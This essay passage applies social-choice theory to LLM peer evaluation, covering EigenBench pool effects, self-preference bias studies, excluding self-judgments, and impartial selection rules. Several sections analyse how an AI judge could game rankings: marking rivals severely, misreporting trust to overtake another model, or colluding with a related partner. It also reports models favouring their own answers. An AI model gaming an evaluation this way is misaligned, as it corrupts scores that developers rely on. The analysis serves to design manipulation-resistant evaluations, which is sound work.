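Uneven comparisons also cause trouble when an evaluator pools two batches of data. *Order preservation* applies when all players have played equally often within each batch. If A ranks at least as high as B in both batches, A must also rank at least as high in the combined data, and strictly higher if it ranked strictly higher in either batch. Csató (2018) proved in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* that this conflicts with self-consistency. Suppose that in the first batch all the matches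 around the ring end in draws, so everyone ties. In the second, A and B both lose to C and draw with D, so A and B tie and C ranks above D. Order preservation then requires A and B to tie overall and C to rank above D. But in the first batch B drew with C while A drew with the lower-ranked D, so self-consistency requires B to rank above A.

Csató describes this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. An evaluator who adds a new batch of scenarios to an old one can't assume that an order found in both batches will hold when they are combined. Scoring each batch separately and then combining the scores doesn't solve the problem, because Csató shows that no such method is self-consistent if it treats all players alike and all batches alike.

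### What happened when EigenBench's pool grew

Chang and colleagues tested how much EigenBench scores depend on the pool. They scored Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3 on kindness, then added Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both. To make the scores comparable, they kept the average trust score of the original four models fixed. Gemini always came first among the four and DeepSeek last, but the order of the other two changed:

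| Pool | Grok 4 | GPT-4.1 | Grok's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1501 | 1482 | 19 |
| With Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1499 | 1484 | 15 |
| With Claude 4 Sonnet | 1486 | 1477 | 9 |
| With both | 1478 | 1487 | −9 |

Sampling error could have produced much of this apparent failure of independence, in which adding models changed the order of the others. The pool with Sonnet contains the same five models as the main five-model run, in which GPT-4.1 led Grok by 1478 to 1471. When these models were scored on AskReddit questions, GPT-4.1 led by 1478 to 1468. With the same models and constitution, the gap has therefore ranged from a 9-point lead for Grok to a 10-point lead for GPT-4.1. Different scenarios might explain some of this variation, but the rest is noise.

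The table gives another reason for doubt. If all judges have about the same weight and don't change their views of Grok and GPT-4.1, the gap in each pool should be roughly the average of the judges' individual gaps. The original four judges average 19, for a total of 76. Adding Haiku lowers the average to 15, so Haiku's own gap should be about 5 × 15 − 76 = −1. By the same calculation, Sonnet's should be about −31. With both added, the average would be (76 − 1 − 31)/6, or about 7, so Grok should still have led. The actual gap is 16 points lower, which is about as large as the differences between runs with the same five models.

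So the newcomers, especially Sonnet, may well have reduced Grok's lead, but these numbers don't show that they reversed the order. If the four runs reused the same verdicts, much of the noise would cancel out, and the evidence for a reversal would be stronger. More data would also help. Chang and colleagues found that, in their pool of 37 models, the difference between scores from two separate samples shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving the noise takes about four times as many comparisons.

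A better test would resample the verdicts many times, score each resample with and without the newcomers, and count how often the order of Grok and GPT-4.1 changes. It could also add each newcomer only as a judge and, separately, only as a candidate, because the two roles affect the order in different ways.

### When a new model is also a new judge

Adding a candidate to an ordinary election doesn't add a ballot, so if voters preferred A to B before C entered, they have no obvious reason to change their minds. But when C joins a pool of AI judges, it also judges A and B, which makes it a new voter as well as a new candidate. People don't generally consider an election unfair because one more voter changed the result, and even approval voting allows this. For example, if A and B have three endorsements each and C endorses only B, B moves ahead.

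There is also a case for letting judgments *about* C affect the order of A and B. If kind models are better judges of kindness, evidence that C is kind is also evidence that C's opinion of A and B deserves weight. A rule that ignored the other judges' views of C would then discard relevant information.

The argument for independence is that releasing another model doesn't change the constitution or how the existing models behave. Without independence, a developer who wants to know whether A or B is kinder could get one answer in March and another in April, although neither model had changed. Whoever chooses the pool could also determine the answer by adding models that favour A. And if the new models' judgments are no better informed than the existing ones, changing the order doesn't improve it.

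These arguments apply to different effects. A change in the order of A and B is easy to defend if it comes from C's verdict on them and C is a competent judge. It is harder to defend if it occurs because C, as a candidate, takes more approval from A than from B. That effect is not evidence of which of the two is kinder, and an evaluator can remove it by dividing each judge's trust among only the original models when comparing them. The change in the old judges' weights is disputed because it is justified only if the models that score well are better judges.

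With outside judges, a new model would not bring its own vote. Chang and colleagues describe a way to include people as judges alongside the models, by reserving a fixed share of the total weight for them. They tried this with six models and two people, varying each person's weight. The larger the reserved share, the less influence a new model can have as a judge. But even if people had all the weight, a new candidate could still take approval unevenly from the others, because each person's trust also adds up to a fixed total.

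An evaluator who wants a published order to stay fixed can go further and freeze the panel. The original models keep their weights and the trust they have given each other, and later models enter only as candidates. No newcomer can then change the order of the originals. But a newcomer's endorsements would not count even if it ranked first, while those of the lowest-ranked original model still would. Freezing the panel would therefore sacrifice endorsement transitivity, which was the reason for weighting the judges.

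## What is lost when models may not judge themselves?

EigenBench lets models judge their own answers, so the trust a model gives itself adds to its score. If models favour their own answers, part of each score reflects that bias. Self-judgment exclusion removes models' verdicts on their own answers. This conflicts with unanimity, although it seems to discard little information because the other models still judge every answer.

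### Do models favour their own answers?

*Agents-as-Peers* describes an evaluation in which twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and marked every answer, including its own, from 1 to 10. The ranking excludes the marks models gave themselves and averages the 55,440 they gave each other, with names hidden and the answers in random order. Most models gave themselves higher marks than the other models gave them, although several gave themselves about the same or lower.

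The researchers repeated the procedure on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with an answer key that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.904, and self-scores at 0.538. This supports excluding self-scores, but the comparison favours peer scores. Each peer score averages 11 judges, while each self-score comes from one. The self-scores also come from 12 different judges, so a severe model gives itself a lower score than a lenient one does, even if neither favours itself. A fairer test would compare the self-scores with marks from a single outside judge.

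On the models' own questions, where no answer key exists, peer scores had a correlation of 0.520 with one researcher's ratings of 540 answers.

Several newer experiments are designed to separate bias from real differences in quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight anonymized answers to each question. They compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

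A judge that ranked partly at random would rank weak answers too high and strong ones too low. Such randomness might explain the small gaps for the two Qwen models, whose answers came last, but not the gap of 0.97 for Claude Opus 5, whose answers came first. Still, Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so the other seven judges may sometimes be the ones that are wrong.

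Results on questions with known answers support letting models judge themselves less than they first seemed to. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were right. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and another model got it right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

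*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge still chose it. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference in four earlier experiments, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Some models still showed a large bias. On open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior ones.

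Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own work when writing style is removed. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200, then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher average ratings. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.181 points with all ten judges, and 0.003 without two that gave almost everything the same ratings. When the analysis of all ten let the bias differ between judges, it found no significant average effect but large differences between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge is impartial.

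These results suggest that self-preference in blind tests comes largely from the text of the answers. This matters for judging values because a model that takes kindness to mean frankness will probably both write and prefer frank answers. It can favour its own answers without recognising them, and it will also favour similar answers from other models, so excluding its verdicts on itself removes only part of the effect. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge of image-based tasks favoured its own output, and some also favoured models from their own family.

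Recognition may still add to the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own answers more when they correctly identified them. Blinding can help with this, but the evidence on showing names is mixed. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges which model wrote each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, the judge rated it about 0.4 points higher than under the label "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Perhaps a model doesn't always connect its product name with itself, while "your own selection" is unambiguous.

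### A cycle that every counted judge supports

Suppose an evaluator decides to exclude self-judgments. Each model then ranks only the others. With three models, the verdicts might be:

- A prefers B to C.
- B prefers C to A.
- C prefers A to B.

Only one judge's verdict counts for each pair, so unanimity requires B to rank above C, C above A and A above B. These form a cycle, so no transitive ranking can satisfy all three.

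With one judge per pair, "unanimity" may sound like an exaggeration. But the same thing can happen with four models:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| B | C | D | A |
| C | D | A | B |
| D | A | B | C |

C and D both prefer A to B, A and D both prefer B to C, A and B both prefer C to D, and B and C both prefer D to A. So unanimity requires A to rank above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A.

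Ando, Ohara and Yamamoto (2003), in *Impossibility Theorems on Mutual Evaluation*, prove that when self-judgments are excluded, unanimous judgments can form a cycle in any pool of three or more models. Suppose the models are arranged in a circle and each ranks the others in order, starting with the model after itself. Each judge then ranks every model above the next one around the circle, except in pairs that include the judge, where its verdicts don't count. Everyone who judges a neighbouring pair therefore agrees on its order, and those orders form a cycle. So no rule can always return a transitive ranking and respect unanimity.

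This theorem reaches a contradiction without the independence axiom that Arrow's theorem needs. In Arrow's setting, a dictatorship satisfies unanimity by copying one judge's ranking, but that doesn't work here because no judge ranks every model. Replacing rankings with marks or shares of trust doesn't help either, because these can form the same cycle.

The theorem shows that the conflict can happen, but it needs a very unusual set of judgments. A unanimous cycle must include every model, because a model outside the cycle would judge every pair in it, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle. The cycle therefore fixes every judge's entire ranking. If each model ranked the others at random, such a cycle would occur a quarter of the time with three models, once in 216 times with four and once in 331,776 times with five. Real judges tend to agree more than random ones, which should make it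 rarer still. When strict rankings don't produce such a cycle, some transitive ranking respects every unanimous verdict, though a particular rule may not find it.

Ando and colleagues also tried weakening unanimity, so that if all the judges who count prefer A to B, A must rank at least as high as B. A rule can then rank all the models equally in the circular example. But if the rule must also satisfy independence, it has to rank them equally whatever the judgments are. By independence, since A and B tie in the circular example, they must tie whenever all their judges prefer A to B, and the same is true of every other pair. For any two models, A and B, suppose a third model, C, is moved to the bottom of every other judge's ranking. C must then tie with both A and B, so A and B must tie with each other. By independence, moving C can't change how A and B rank against each other, so they must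 have tied before the move too.

Ando and colleagues prove that, even if unanimity is dropped entirely, any transitive rule that satisfies independence must give at least one pair of models the same order, or a tie, whatever the judgments are.

### When everyone prefers the loser

Common rules can violate unanimity even when there is no cycle. Ng and Sun (2003), in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*, describe a paradox in which B ranks above A although everyone, including B, prefers A. The following marks produce it:

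| | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 | 9 |
| Judge B | 2 | 1 |
| Judge C | 6 | 5 |
| *Total* | 18 | 15 |
| *Total without self-judgments* | 8 | 14 |

Each judge gives A one more point than B. When we exclude the self-judgments, A loses a 10 and B loses only a 1, so B wins by 14 to 8. The two models are now scored by different sets of judges, with B's total including a generous mark from A and A's total including a severe mark from B. C is the only judge whose scores count for both models, and C prefers A.

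Ng and Sun prove that no rule that excludes self-judgments can meet a set of conditions that includes neutrality, monotonicity (roughly, that better marks can't harm a candidate) and a weak form of unanimity. They discuss several remedies and find none ideal, though they think some would be acceptable in most cases.

Using ranks instead of marks is one way to prevent such reversals. Under the Borda count, each judge in a pool of n models gives n − 2 points to its favourite among the others, one fewer to the next, and so on down to zero. Suppose all n − 2 judges other than A and B prefer A to B. Each gives A at least one more point than B, so A leads by at least n − 2 points before A's and B's ballots are counted. A's ballot can give B at most n − 2 points, and B's ballot can't reduce A's score, so B can tie with A but not overtake it.

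*Collective Evaluation Problem* (Okumura, 2024) credits Shinji Ohseto with proving in 2007 that the Borda count satisfies this weak form of unanimity when people rate each other. If every shared judge ranks A above B, B can at most tie with A, and only if every shared judge places B directly below A, A ranks B first and B ranks A last. However, the Borda count ignores how strongly a judge prefers one model to another and violates independence.

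### Why self-trust protects unanimity

The eigenvector rule respects unanimity if self-judgments count. The score of each model is a weighted sum of its column, so

t_A − t_B = Σ_i t_i (T_iA − T_iB).

If every judge, including A and B, gives A a larger share than B, every difference in brackets is positive. The weights t_i are never negative and sum to 1, so A scores higher. This holds for any such weights, including equal ones, as long as the same weights apply to both columns.

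Without self-judgments, T_AA and T_BB are zero, and the equation becomes

t_A − t_B = Σ_{i≠A,B} t_i (T_iA − T_iB) + t_B T_BA − t_A T_AB.

The sum contains the judges who compare A with B, and unanimity makes it positive. But the last two terms compare what B gives A with what A gives B, and unanimity says nothing about those. If A is generous to B and B gives most of its trust to a third model, B can overtake A. Here is an example in which all three judges prefer A to B:

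| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Judge B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Judge C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| *Eigenvector score* | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| *Eigenvector score without self-judgments* | 0.283 | 0.367 | 0.350 |

Excluding self-judgments and rescaling the rows moves B from last place to first. C's preference for A contributes 0.07 to A's lead over B, but A passes 0.227 of its score to B and gets only 0.073 back. A plain average of the rescaled rows also puts B first.

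Keeping self-judgments protects unanimity partly by making it apply less often. Unanimity now requires A to rank above B only if B also judges A's answers better than its own. If every model put itself first, the axiom would never apply. Suppose A and C each give A 0.4 and the other two models 0.3 each, while B gives itself 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The eigenvector rule then gives B a score of 0.75, although both other judges prefer A. Unanimity allows this because B's vote for itself counts, but excluding self-judgments is meant to prevent such results.

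Models don't always rank their own answers first. In the rankings by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own above only 18.8%. So unanimity would still apply to some pairs, mainly those with a large gap in quality.

### The reward for being severe

Exclusion also changes scores when nobody favours anyone. Suppose three models write equally good answers and each judge gives everyone the same mark. A always gives 5, B always gives 7 and C always gives 9. With self-judgments, all three average 7. Without them, A's marks are 7 and 9, B's are 5 and 9, and C's are 5 and 7. The averages are 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. The most severe judge wins because it is the only model that doesn't receive its own low marks. (A model could also mark others down deliberately for this reason.)

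This reward shrinks as the pool grows. If one judge's marks are g points lower than another's in a pool of n models, the severe judge gains g/(n − 1) points on the generous one. A gap of 4 points gives the severe judge a gain of 2 points in a pool of three models but only 0.36 in a pool of twelve.

In *Agents-as-Peers*, the average mark each of the twelve models gave to others correlated at −0.685 with its own peer score, which fits the direction of this effect. Models with higher scores tended to mark more severely. Excluding self-judgments explains some of this correlation. A severe judge doesn't receive its own low marks, and a strong model looks more severe because the average mark it gives leaves out its own good answers. But if quality and severity were unrelated and varied by the same amount, these two effects would produce a correlation of only about −0.18 in a pool of twelve.

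Better models may also notice more faults. Chance could have contributed too, because there are only twelve models and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.90 to −0.18. *Agents-as-Peers* warns against concluding that stronger models are inherently harsher.

To check whether severity had distorted the ranking, they also estimated each judge's severity and adjusted for it. No model moved by more than one place, and the rank correlation with the original order was 0.993. So the reward for severity is a minor problem in a pool like theirs, though it is serious in small pools.

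### Putting judges on the same scale

The most obvious repair is to rescale each judge's marks. If we make each judge's marks sum to 1, the judges who gave only 5s, only 7s and only 9s each divide their trust equally between the other two models, so all three models tie. *Agents-as-Peers* tested a similar repair, which gives each judge's marks the same average and spread. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.979 with the original, and no model moved more than two places.

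Rescaling doesn't restore unanimity. The rows in the last trust matrix already summed to 1 after the exclusion, and B still came first.

Excluding self-judgments can also shrink the best model's lead. Suppose all judges agree that A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. With self-judgments, the eigenvector scores are in the same proportions, and A leads B by 120 Elo points. Without them, the 4/7 of A's trust that it had placed in itself goes to the others, so A's rescaled row gives B two thirds and C one third. The scores are now in the proportions 12, 10 and 6, and A's lead over B falls to 32 Elo points, although no judge was biased and no opinion changed. The ranking stays the same in this case, but noise can more easily reverse a lead this small.

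### Filling in the missing marks

Another repair is to estimate the mark each model would give itself if it judged its own answers as it judges others'. In the example with marks, C gives A one point more than B. If judges differ only in severity, A's mark of 9 for B implies that A would give itself 10, and B's mark of 2 for A implies that B would give itself 1. These estimates equal the marks we excluded, and they restore A's win by 18 to 15. If we instead filled each gap with the model's average mark from the others, B would still win by 21 to 12.

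If the dimension d is small, EigenBench's fit predicts the missing self-judgments on the diagonal. In the example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, these predictions would restore A's full lead.

Predicting a model's self-judgments from its judgments of others removes any bias that comes from the model recognising its own answers, but not a preference that comes from its reading of the constitution, because the lens contains that reading. If a model values frankness in others and writes frank answers, the fit will predict that it likes its own. An evaluator who excluded self-judgments to prevent favouritism may accept that prediction, but one who thinks a model's own standards should never support its own score will not.

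Filling in the diagonal with estimated self-judgments doesn't escape the impossibility theorem. The estimates are computed from the verdicts that count, so the whole procedure is still a rule for combining those verdicts. In the three-model cycle, any procedure that treats the models alike must rank them equally. The eigenvector rule respects unanimity among the completed rows, but this guarantee is weaker because B may still win when C prefers A to B and the fit predicts that B would prefer itself.

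### Adding an outside judge

Outside judges can affect whether a rule can always return a transitive ranking and respect unanimity. Two models are linked if at least one judge evaluates both. Okumura showed that such a rule exists if and only if, for every closed loop of links, at least one judge evaluates all the models in the loop.

When models judge only each other, a loop runs through the whole pool, and no judge evaluates every model in it. Adding one outside judge who evaluates every model is enough to meet the condition. Suppose a person joins the three-model cycle and ranks the models A, B, C. B's preference for C over A is no longer unanimous, so the order A, B, C respects every unanimous verdict. The same holds for any pool, because the outside judge would have to agree with every step of a unanimous cycle, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle.

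The outside judge doesn't make every rule respect unanimity. If a person joins the judges in the example with marks and gives A 6 and B 5, B still wins by 19 to 14. An evaluator needs a rule that checks for unanimous verdicts, such as one that fills the places from the top down, each time choosing the highest-scoring model that no remaining model unanimously beats. Such a model always exists if at least one judge evaluates every model.

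Okumura shows that adding independence doesn't change the condition for a rule to exist. But if any judge evaluates every model, a rule that meets all three requirements must have a dictator, as in Arrow's theorem. Since the models don't rank themselves, the dictator must be an outside judge. An evaluator who wants to avoid a dictator must give up independence or make sure no loop of lines passes through the whole pool.

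The second option is possible without outside judges, but only if the models compare few pairs. With four models, C could compare A with B, D could compare B with C, and A and B could both compare C with D. The compared pairs then form a chain from A to D with no loops, so a rule can satisfy transitivity, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. But C alone would decide the order of A and B, D alone the order of B and C, and no model would compare A with D.

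## Can a model be stopped from raising its own score by how it judges?

A model's verdicts on other models affect its own score even if its verdicts on itself don't count. Suppose A, B and C divide their trust like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Judge C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Eigenvector score* | 0.381 | 0.359 | 0.260 |

If C gives all its trust to A, C's own score rises to 0.266. B can move from second place to first by lowering A's score. If B reports (0.35, 0, 0.65), its own score falls to 0.353, but A's falls to 0.298.

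Impartiality would rule out both effects. B would still come first if it honestly held the opinions in its false report, so the effect doesn't depend on whether AI judges misreport on purpose.

### Why a model's verdicts come back to it

In the rotating judgeship, where each judge picks the next in proportion to its trust, a model's score is the share of rounds in which it is the judge. C judges 26% of the rounds, so its turns are 3.84 rounds apart on average. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, use the same fact about web pages: a score is 1 divided by the expected return time. For model i, the return time is

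1/t_i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} T_ij h_j,

where h_j is the expected number of rounds the judgeship takes to reach i from j. The 1 is the round in which i picks its successor. None of the h_j depends on i's own row, because the count stops as soon as i becomes the judge.

For C, h_A = 1 + 0.6 h_B, because A picks C with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Similarly, h_B = 1 + 0.7 h_A. Solving these gives h_A = 2.76 and h_B = 2.93. C's return time is therefore 3.84 when it splits evenly between A and B. If C gives everything to A instead, its return time falls to 3.76 and its score rises to 0.266.

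So a model that misreports raises its score the most by giving all its trust to the model with the smallest h_j. De Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks*, credit Avrachenkov and Litvak with finding the best strategy for a single web page, and extend the result to a site whose pages can all reach one another. They show that such a site should keep only one link to the outside.

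A judge that knew the other judges' rows could find its best misreport by solving one set of linear equations. Other manipulations are much harder to plan. *Target PageRank* (2026) shows that choosing which links to add to a network to give certain pages prescribed scores is hard even to approximate, unless P = NP.

### How much can a model gain?

Suppose every other judge gives i a share between a and b. Whenever another model is the judge, i has a chance between a and b of being next, so every h_j lies between 1/b and 1/a. The score of i must then lie between a/(1 + a) and b/(1 + b), whatever i reports about the others. C gets 0.4 from A and 0.3 from B, so its score must lie between 0.231 and 0.286. If all the other judges give a model the same share, its verdicts on them can't change its score.

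A model can raise its score far more by how it judges itself than by how it judges others. In the original three-model example, A and B both give C a share of 0.2, so C's h_j are both 5. C gives itself 0.5 and the others 0.5 in total, so its return time is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and its score is 0.286. If C gave itself 0.9 instead, its return time would fall to 1.5 and its score would rise to 0.667. Excluding self-judgments therefore removes the easiest way to cheat.

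Gains can also be large on the web, where a random surfer may take a very long time to return to a page. Was and Skibski note that PageRank's axioms protect against two manipulations, multiplying a page's links and copying the page, but not against others. Hopcroft and Sheldon describe another, in which two pages link only to each other. With damping at 0.85, a surfer who leaves one of them has a 72% chance (0.85²) of returning in two steps. If surfers previously almost never returned before jumping to a random page, the return time falls to about 28% of what it was, and the page's score rises 3.6-fold. To do the same, an AI judge would need a partner that gave it nearly all of its trust, which is more plausible if the two are related.

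The calculation assumes that i's verdicts change only i's row. In EigenBench this is not quite true if the dimension d is small. All judges' verdicts help to estimate each model's disposition, so i's verdicts on j and k can also change the fitted estimates of how much other judges trust j and k.

### A fixed score doesn't guarantee a fixed place

For three models without self-judgments, the eigenvector scores of A, B and C are in the proportions

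1 − T_BC T_CB : 1 − T_AC T_CA : 1 − T_AB T_BA.

Each model's own term doesn't depend on its own row, so B's term is 0.8 whatever B reports. If B gives C a share x of its trust, A's term is 1 − 0.5x and C's is 0.4 + 0.6x, so B comes first for any x between 0.4 and 2/3. B's honest share for C is 0.3, so B can come first by moving slightly more than a tenth of its trust from A to C. However, B maximises its score by giving all its trust to A, which leaves A ahead by 0.455 to 0.364.

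Under a plain average that excludes self-judgments, no model can change its own score, because its score includes only the shares other judges give it. But B can change its rank. The honest averages are 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C. B's false report lowers A's average to 0.425 and raises C's to 0.525, which moves B from second to first. So the average is impartial if an evaluator only checks whether a model's score passes a fixed bar, but not if the evaluator ranks the models.

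Hopcroft and Sheldon's own remedy has the same limitation. They score each page by the probability that a surfer starting at a random page reaches it before the first random jump. A page's own links don't affect its score, because the surfer can follow them only after reaching the page. With a 15% chance of a jump at each step, the honest scores in our example are 0.850 for A, 0.838 for B and 0.777 for C. After B's false report, they are 0.805, 0.838 and 0.835, so B moves into first place even though its score hasn't changed.

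Such gains have proven limits. A page can't overtake another that has at least twice its score. With the same chance of a jump, it can catch up with at most 13 pages whose scores are at least 50% higher than its own. The limit of 13 is strict on the web, but it has no effect in a pool of twelve models, where each model has only eleven others to catch up with.

### Can any ranking rule be impartial?

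Altman and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, study rules that turn yes-or-no endorsements into a ranking. Their weaker form of impartiality requires that a model can't change its expected place, with ties broken at random, by changing whom it endorses. They also require that all models tie if nobody endorses anyone, and that the order is not the same for every set of endorsements. They then consider three further properties:

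- *Weak monotonicity*: if every endorser of j also endorses k, then k ranks at least as high as j.
- *Weak positive response*: a new endorsement of k never lowers k relative to another model.
- *Weak union*: if two pools don't endorse each other, combining them doesn't change the order within either pool.

For each of these properties, some rule has it and meets all the basic requirements, but no rule that meets those requirements has more than one of the properties. Approval voting and damped PageRank have all three, so neither is impartial.

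The proof for the first two properties is by contradiction. Suppose some sets of endorsements don't make all the models tie, and take one with the fewest endorsements. If any judge drops an endorsement, all the models tie. By impartiality, that judge must have been exactly in the middle, with as many models above it as below it. Any model that receives an endorsement must be at the top, because without the endorsement it would tie with the top model, and gaining one can't lower it. So neither the judges in the middle nor the models at the bottom have endorsers. By monotonicity they must tie, which is a contradiction.

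Each of the stronger versions of the properties conflicts with impartiality on its own. One of them is positive response, the axiom from the approval-voting theorem under which a new endorsement breaks a tie. Two models tie if neither endorses the other. If one then endorses the other, the endorser falls to last place, so it has changed its own result, which impartiality forbids.

The rules that do satisfy a single weak property are useless in practice. One of them ranks all models equally unless one named model, X, endorses another, Y, in which case Y comes first, a third named model comes last, and all the others, including X, tie in the middle. Altman and Tennenholtz also found an impartial rule that ignores the models' names and satisfies weak monotonicity, but it ranks all models equally except in pools of seven or more with one specific pattern of endorsements.

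Under an ordinary rule such as approval voting, a model can raise its own rank by withholding endorsements. In an example from Altman and Tennenholtz's 2006 draft of *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, one model endorses all the others, and the others endorse none. Approval voting ranks that model last. If it withdraws its endorsements, all n models tie, and it gains (n − 1)/2 places on average. In a pool of twelve, that is 5.5 places.

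### Choosing only a winner

An evaluator may only need to find the best model. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) study a similar problem, in which each member of a group nominates one other member. They ask which rules for choosing a winner are impartial.

Their first impossibility result concerns *anonymous ballots*, where the winner depends only on how many nominations each candidate gets, not on who made them. The only impartial rules of this kind choose the same winner whatever the nominations. To see why, suppose some nominations move between models other than k. We can arrange the ballots, keeping the same totals, so that k makes each move, and k's ballot can't affect whether k wins. So whether k wins depends only on k's own total. Now suppose A wins when every model has one nomination, and a different model, B, wins in some other case with s nominations.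 Then in a case where A has one nomination and B has s, both would have to win, which is impossible because there is only one prize.

An impartial rule must therefore treat voters differently, even if all of them are equally good judges. Holzman and Moulin consider their second result more serious. No impartial rule can satisfy both of these conditions:

- *Positive unanimity*: a model that all the others nominate wins.
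- *Negative unanimity*: a model that nobody nominates never wins.

The general proof is difficult, but the case of four models is not. Suppose a rule meets all the requirements. If we average its results over every way of assigning names to the models, we get a lottery that still meets them and treats all the models alike. Four sets of nominations then lead to a contradiction:

| Nominations | What the lottery must do |
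|---|---|
| A → B, B → C, C → D, D → A | Each model has a chance of 1/4, by symmetry |
| A → C, B → C, C → A, D → A | A and C have 1/2 each, by symmetry, because nobody nominates B or D |
| A → B, B → C, C → A, D → A | C has 1/4, since only its vote differs from the first row. A has 1/2, since only its vote differs from the second. D has no nominations, so B has the remaining 1/4 |
| A → B, B → A, C → A, D → A | Only B's vote has changed, so B still has 1/4 and A has at most 3/4 |

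All the others nominate A in the last row, so A should have won for certain.

One can keep either condition. Under *majority with default*, one model is the default winner and its ballot doesn't count. Any other model wins if it gets nominations from at least half of all the models. If none does, the default wins, even if no model nominated it. Alternatively, one model can choose the default by nominating it. The winner then always has a nomination, but the model that chooses the default can never win.

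Holzman and Moulin's *partition method* spreads influence more evenly. It divides at least seven models into districts and works in two steps:

1. A model becomes a local winner if a majority of its own district nominates it. The default model's ballot doesn't count in this step.
2. If there are several local winners, the one with the most nominations from all the other models wins. A fixed order of districts breaks ties. If no district has a local winner, the default model wins.

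A model's ballot can't make that model a local winner or remove another district's local winner. If the model is a local winner, its ballot doesn't count in the second step. Every model can still affect whether any other model wins. The default model can again win without a nomination, but this becomes unlikely if there are many districts and models tend to nominate members of their own district. If each developer's models formed a district, related models would choose the local winners.

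### Does choosing several models help?

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies rules that choose exactly k of n models, where each model may endorse any number of the others, or none. It proves that for every k below n, an impartial rule without randomness must sometimes choose k models with no endorsements while leaving out one that has some. Even when k = n − 1, so that the rule leaves out only one model, that model is sometimes the only one anybody endorses.

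The proof works by counting how often the rule chooses each model. At least one model, say D, is not chosen when nobody endorses anyone. Consider all 2^(n−1) cases in which each of the other models either endorses D or endorses nobody. Suppose the rule always chooses D when D is the only model with endorsements. It then chooses D in every case except the one with no endorsements, which is an odd number of cases. Whether the rule chooses any other model can't depend on that model's own ballot, so the cases in which it is chosen come in pairs that differ only in that ballot. The rule therefore chooses each of the others an even number of times, and the total number of selections is odd. But the rule chooses k models in each case, so the total is k × 2^(n−1), which is even.

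### Splitting the pool at random

Randomness gets around this result. In Alon and colleagues' *random partition*, a coin toss assigns each model to one of two groups. To find a single winner, one group judges the other, and the candidate with the most endorsements from the judges wins. Judges can't win and candidates' endorsements don't count, so the method is impartial even if the models know the groups in advance.

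Suppose A endorses B, B endorses A, C endorses A and B, and D endorses A and C. If C and D are the judges, A beats B by two endorsements to one. But if A and D are the judges, A can't win even though every other model endorses it. B and C tie with one endorsement each, and a random draw decides the winner.

There are 16 ways to divide the four models. If we choose at random whenever candidates tie or there are no candidates, the chances of winning are:

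| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random partition | 41% | 28% | 19% | 12.5% |
| Random order (explained below) | 54% | 29% | 17% | 0% |

The winner of the random partition has 1.97 endorsements on average, about two thirds of A's total. For any set of endorsements, the winner's average is at least a quarter of the highest total, because the most endorsed model is a candidate half the time, and on average half of its endorsers are then judges.

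The guarantee is weakest when the pool has only one endorsement. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, show that it improves when the best model has more support. When that model has ten endorsements, the guarantee is 44% of the highest total.

To select k models, Alon and colleagues divide the pool into more groups and choose a share of the winners from each, using only the other groups' endorsements. If the number of groups is about the cube root of k, the expected total of endorsements for the chosen models approaches the highest possible total as k grows. A developer drawing up a long shortlist would therefore lose a smaller share of the possible endorsements than one choosing a single winner.

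A random partition can also give better judges more weight. The evaluator can calculate eigenvector scores from the judges' verdicts on one another, then weight each judge's verdicts on the candidates by its score. The method stays impartial because it still ignores the candidates' verdicts.

### Taking the models in random order

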